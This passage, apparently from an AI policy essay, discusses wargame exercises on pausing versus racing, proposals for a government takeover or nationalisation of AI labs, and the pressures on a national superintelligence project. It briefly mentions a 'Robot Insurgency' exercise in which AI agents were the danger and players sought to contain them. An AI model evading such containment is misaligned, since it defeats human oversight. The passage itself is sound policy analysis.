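The exercise probably made racing more attractive than a real pause would. Players learned about China's programme before they heard from the American company, which asked for help to continue and gave no reason to stop. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, where the danger came from the AI agents, players wanted to contain the agents and work with China. The difference suggests that officials' responses depend heavily on what they hear first. A lab that announces its most advanced model and its reason for pausing on the same day may draw more attention to the model than to the reason.

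A government takeover of AI labs is also a real possibility. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites this proposal and a RAND finding that labs may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. It suggests that officials may seek more control over AI development as they learn more about the dangers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would ask the Energy Department for options that include nationalisation.

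How officials respond depends partly on whether a better model would reduce the danger. The case for a faster race, like Clayton's argument for being first, is stronger for software flaws than for loss of control. Faster development might help produce treatments for a novice's biological weapon, but it would also give more people access to the dangerous knowledge unless safeguards improved too.

A government takeover of a lab could include a pause. Officials who wanted to move the lab's work to a secure site would have to interrupt it, possibly for months. A government that ran the project could also order it to stop, as Nixon did with the US biological weapons programme. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rivals would see a national superintelligence project as a bid for dominance, and that satellites could easily find its data centres. Its officials would be under strong pressure to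 finish before anyone attacked it.
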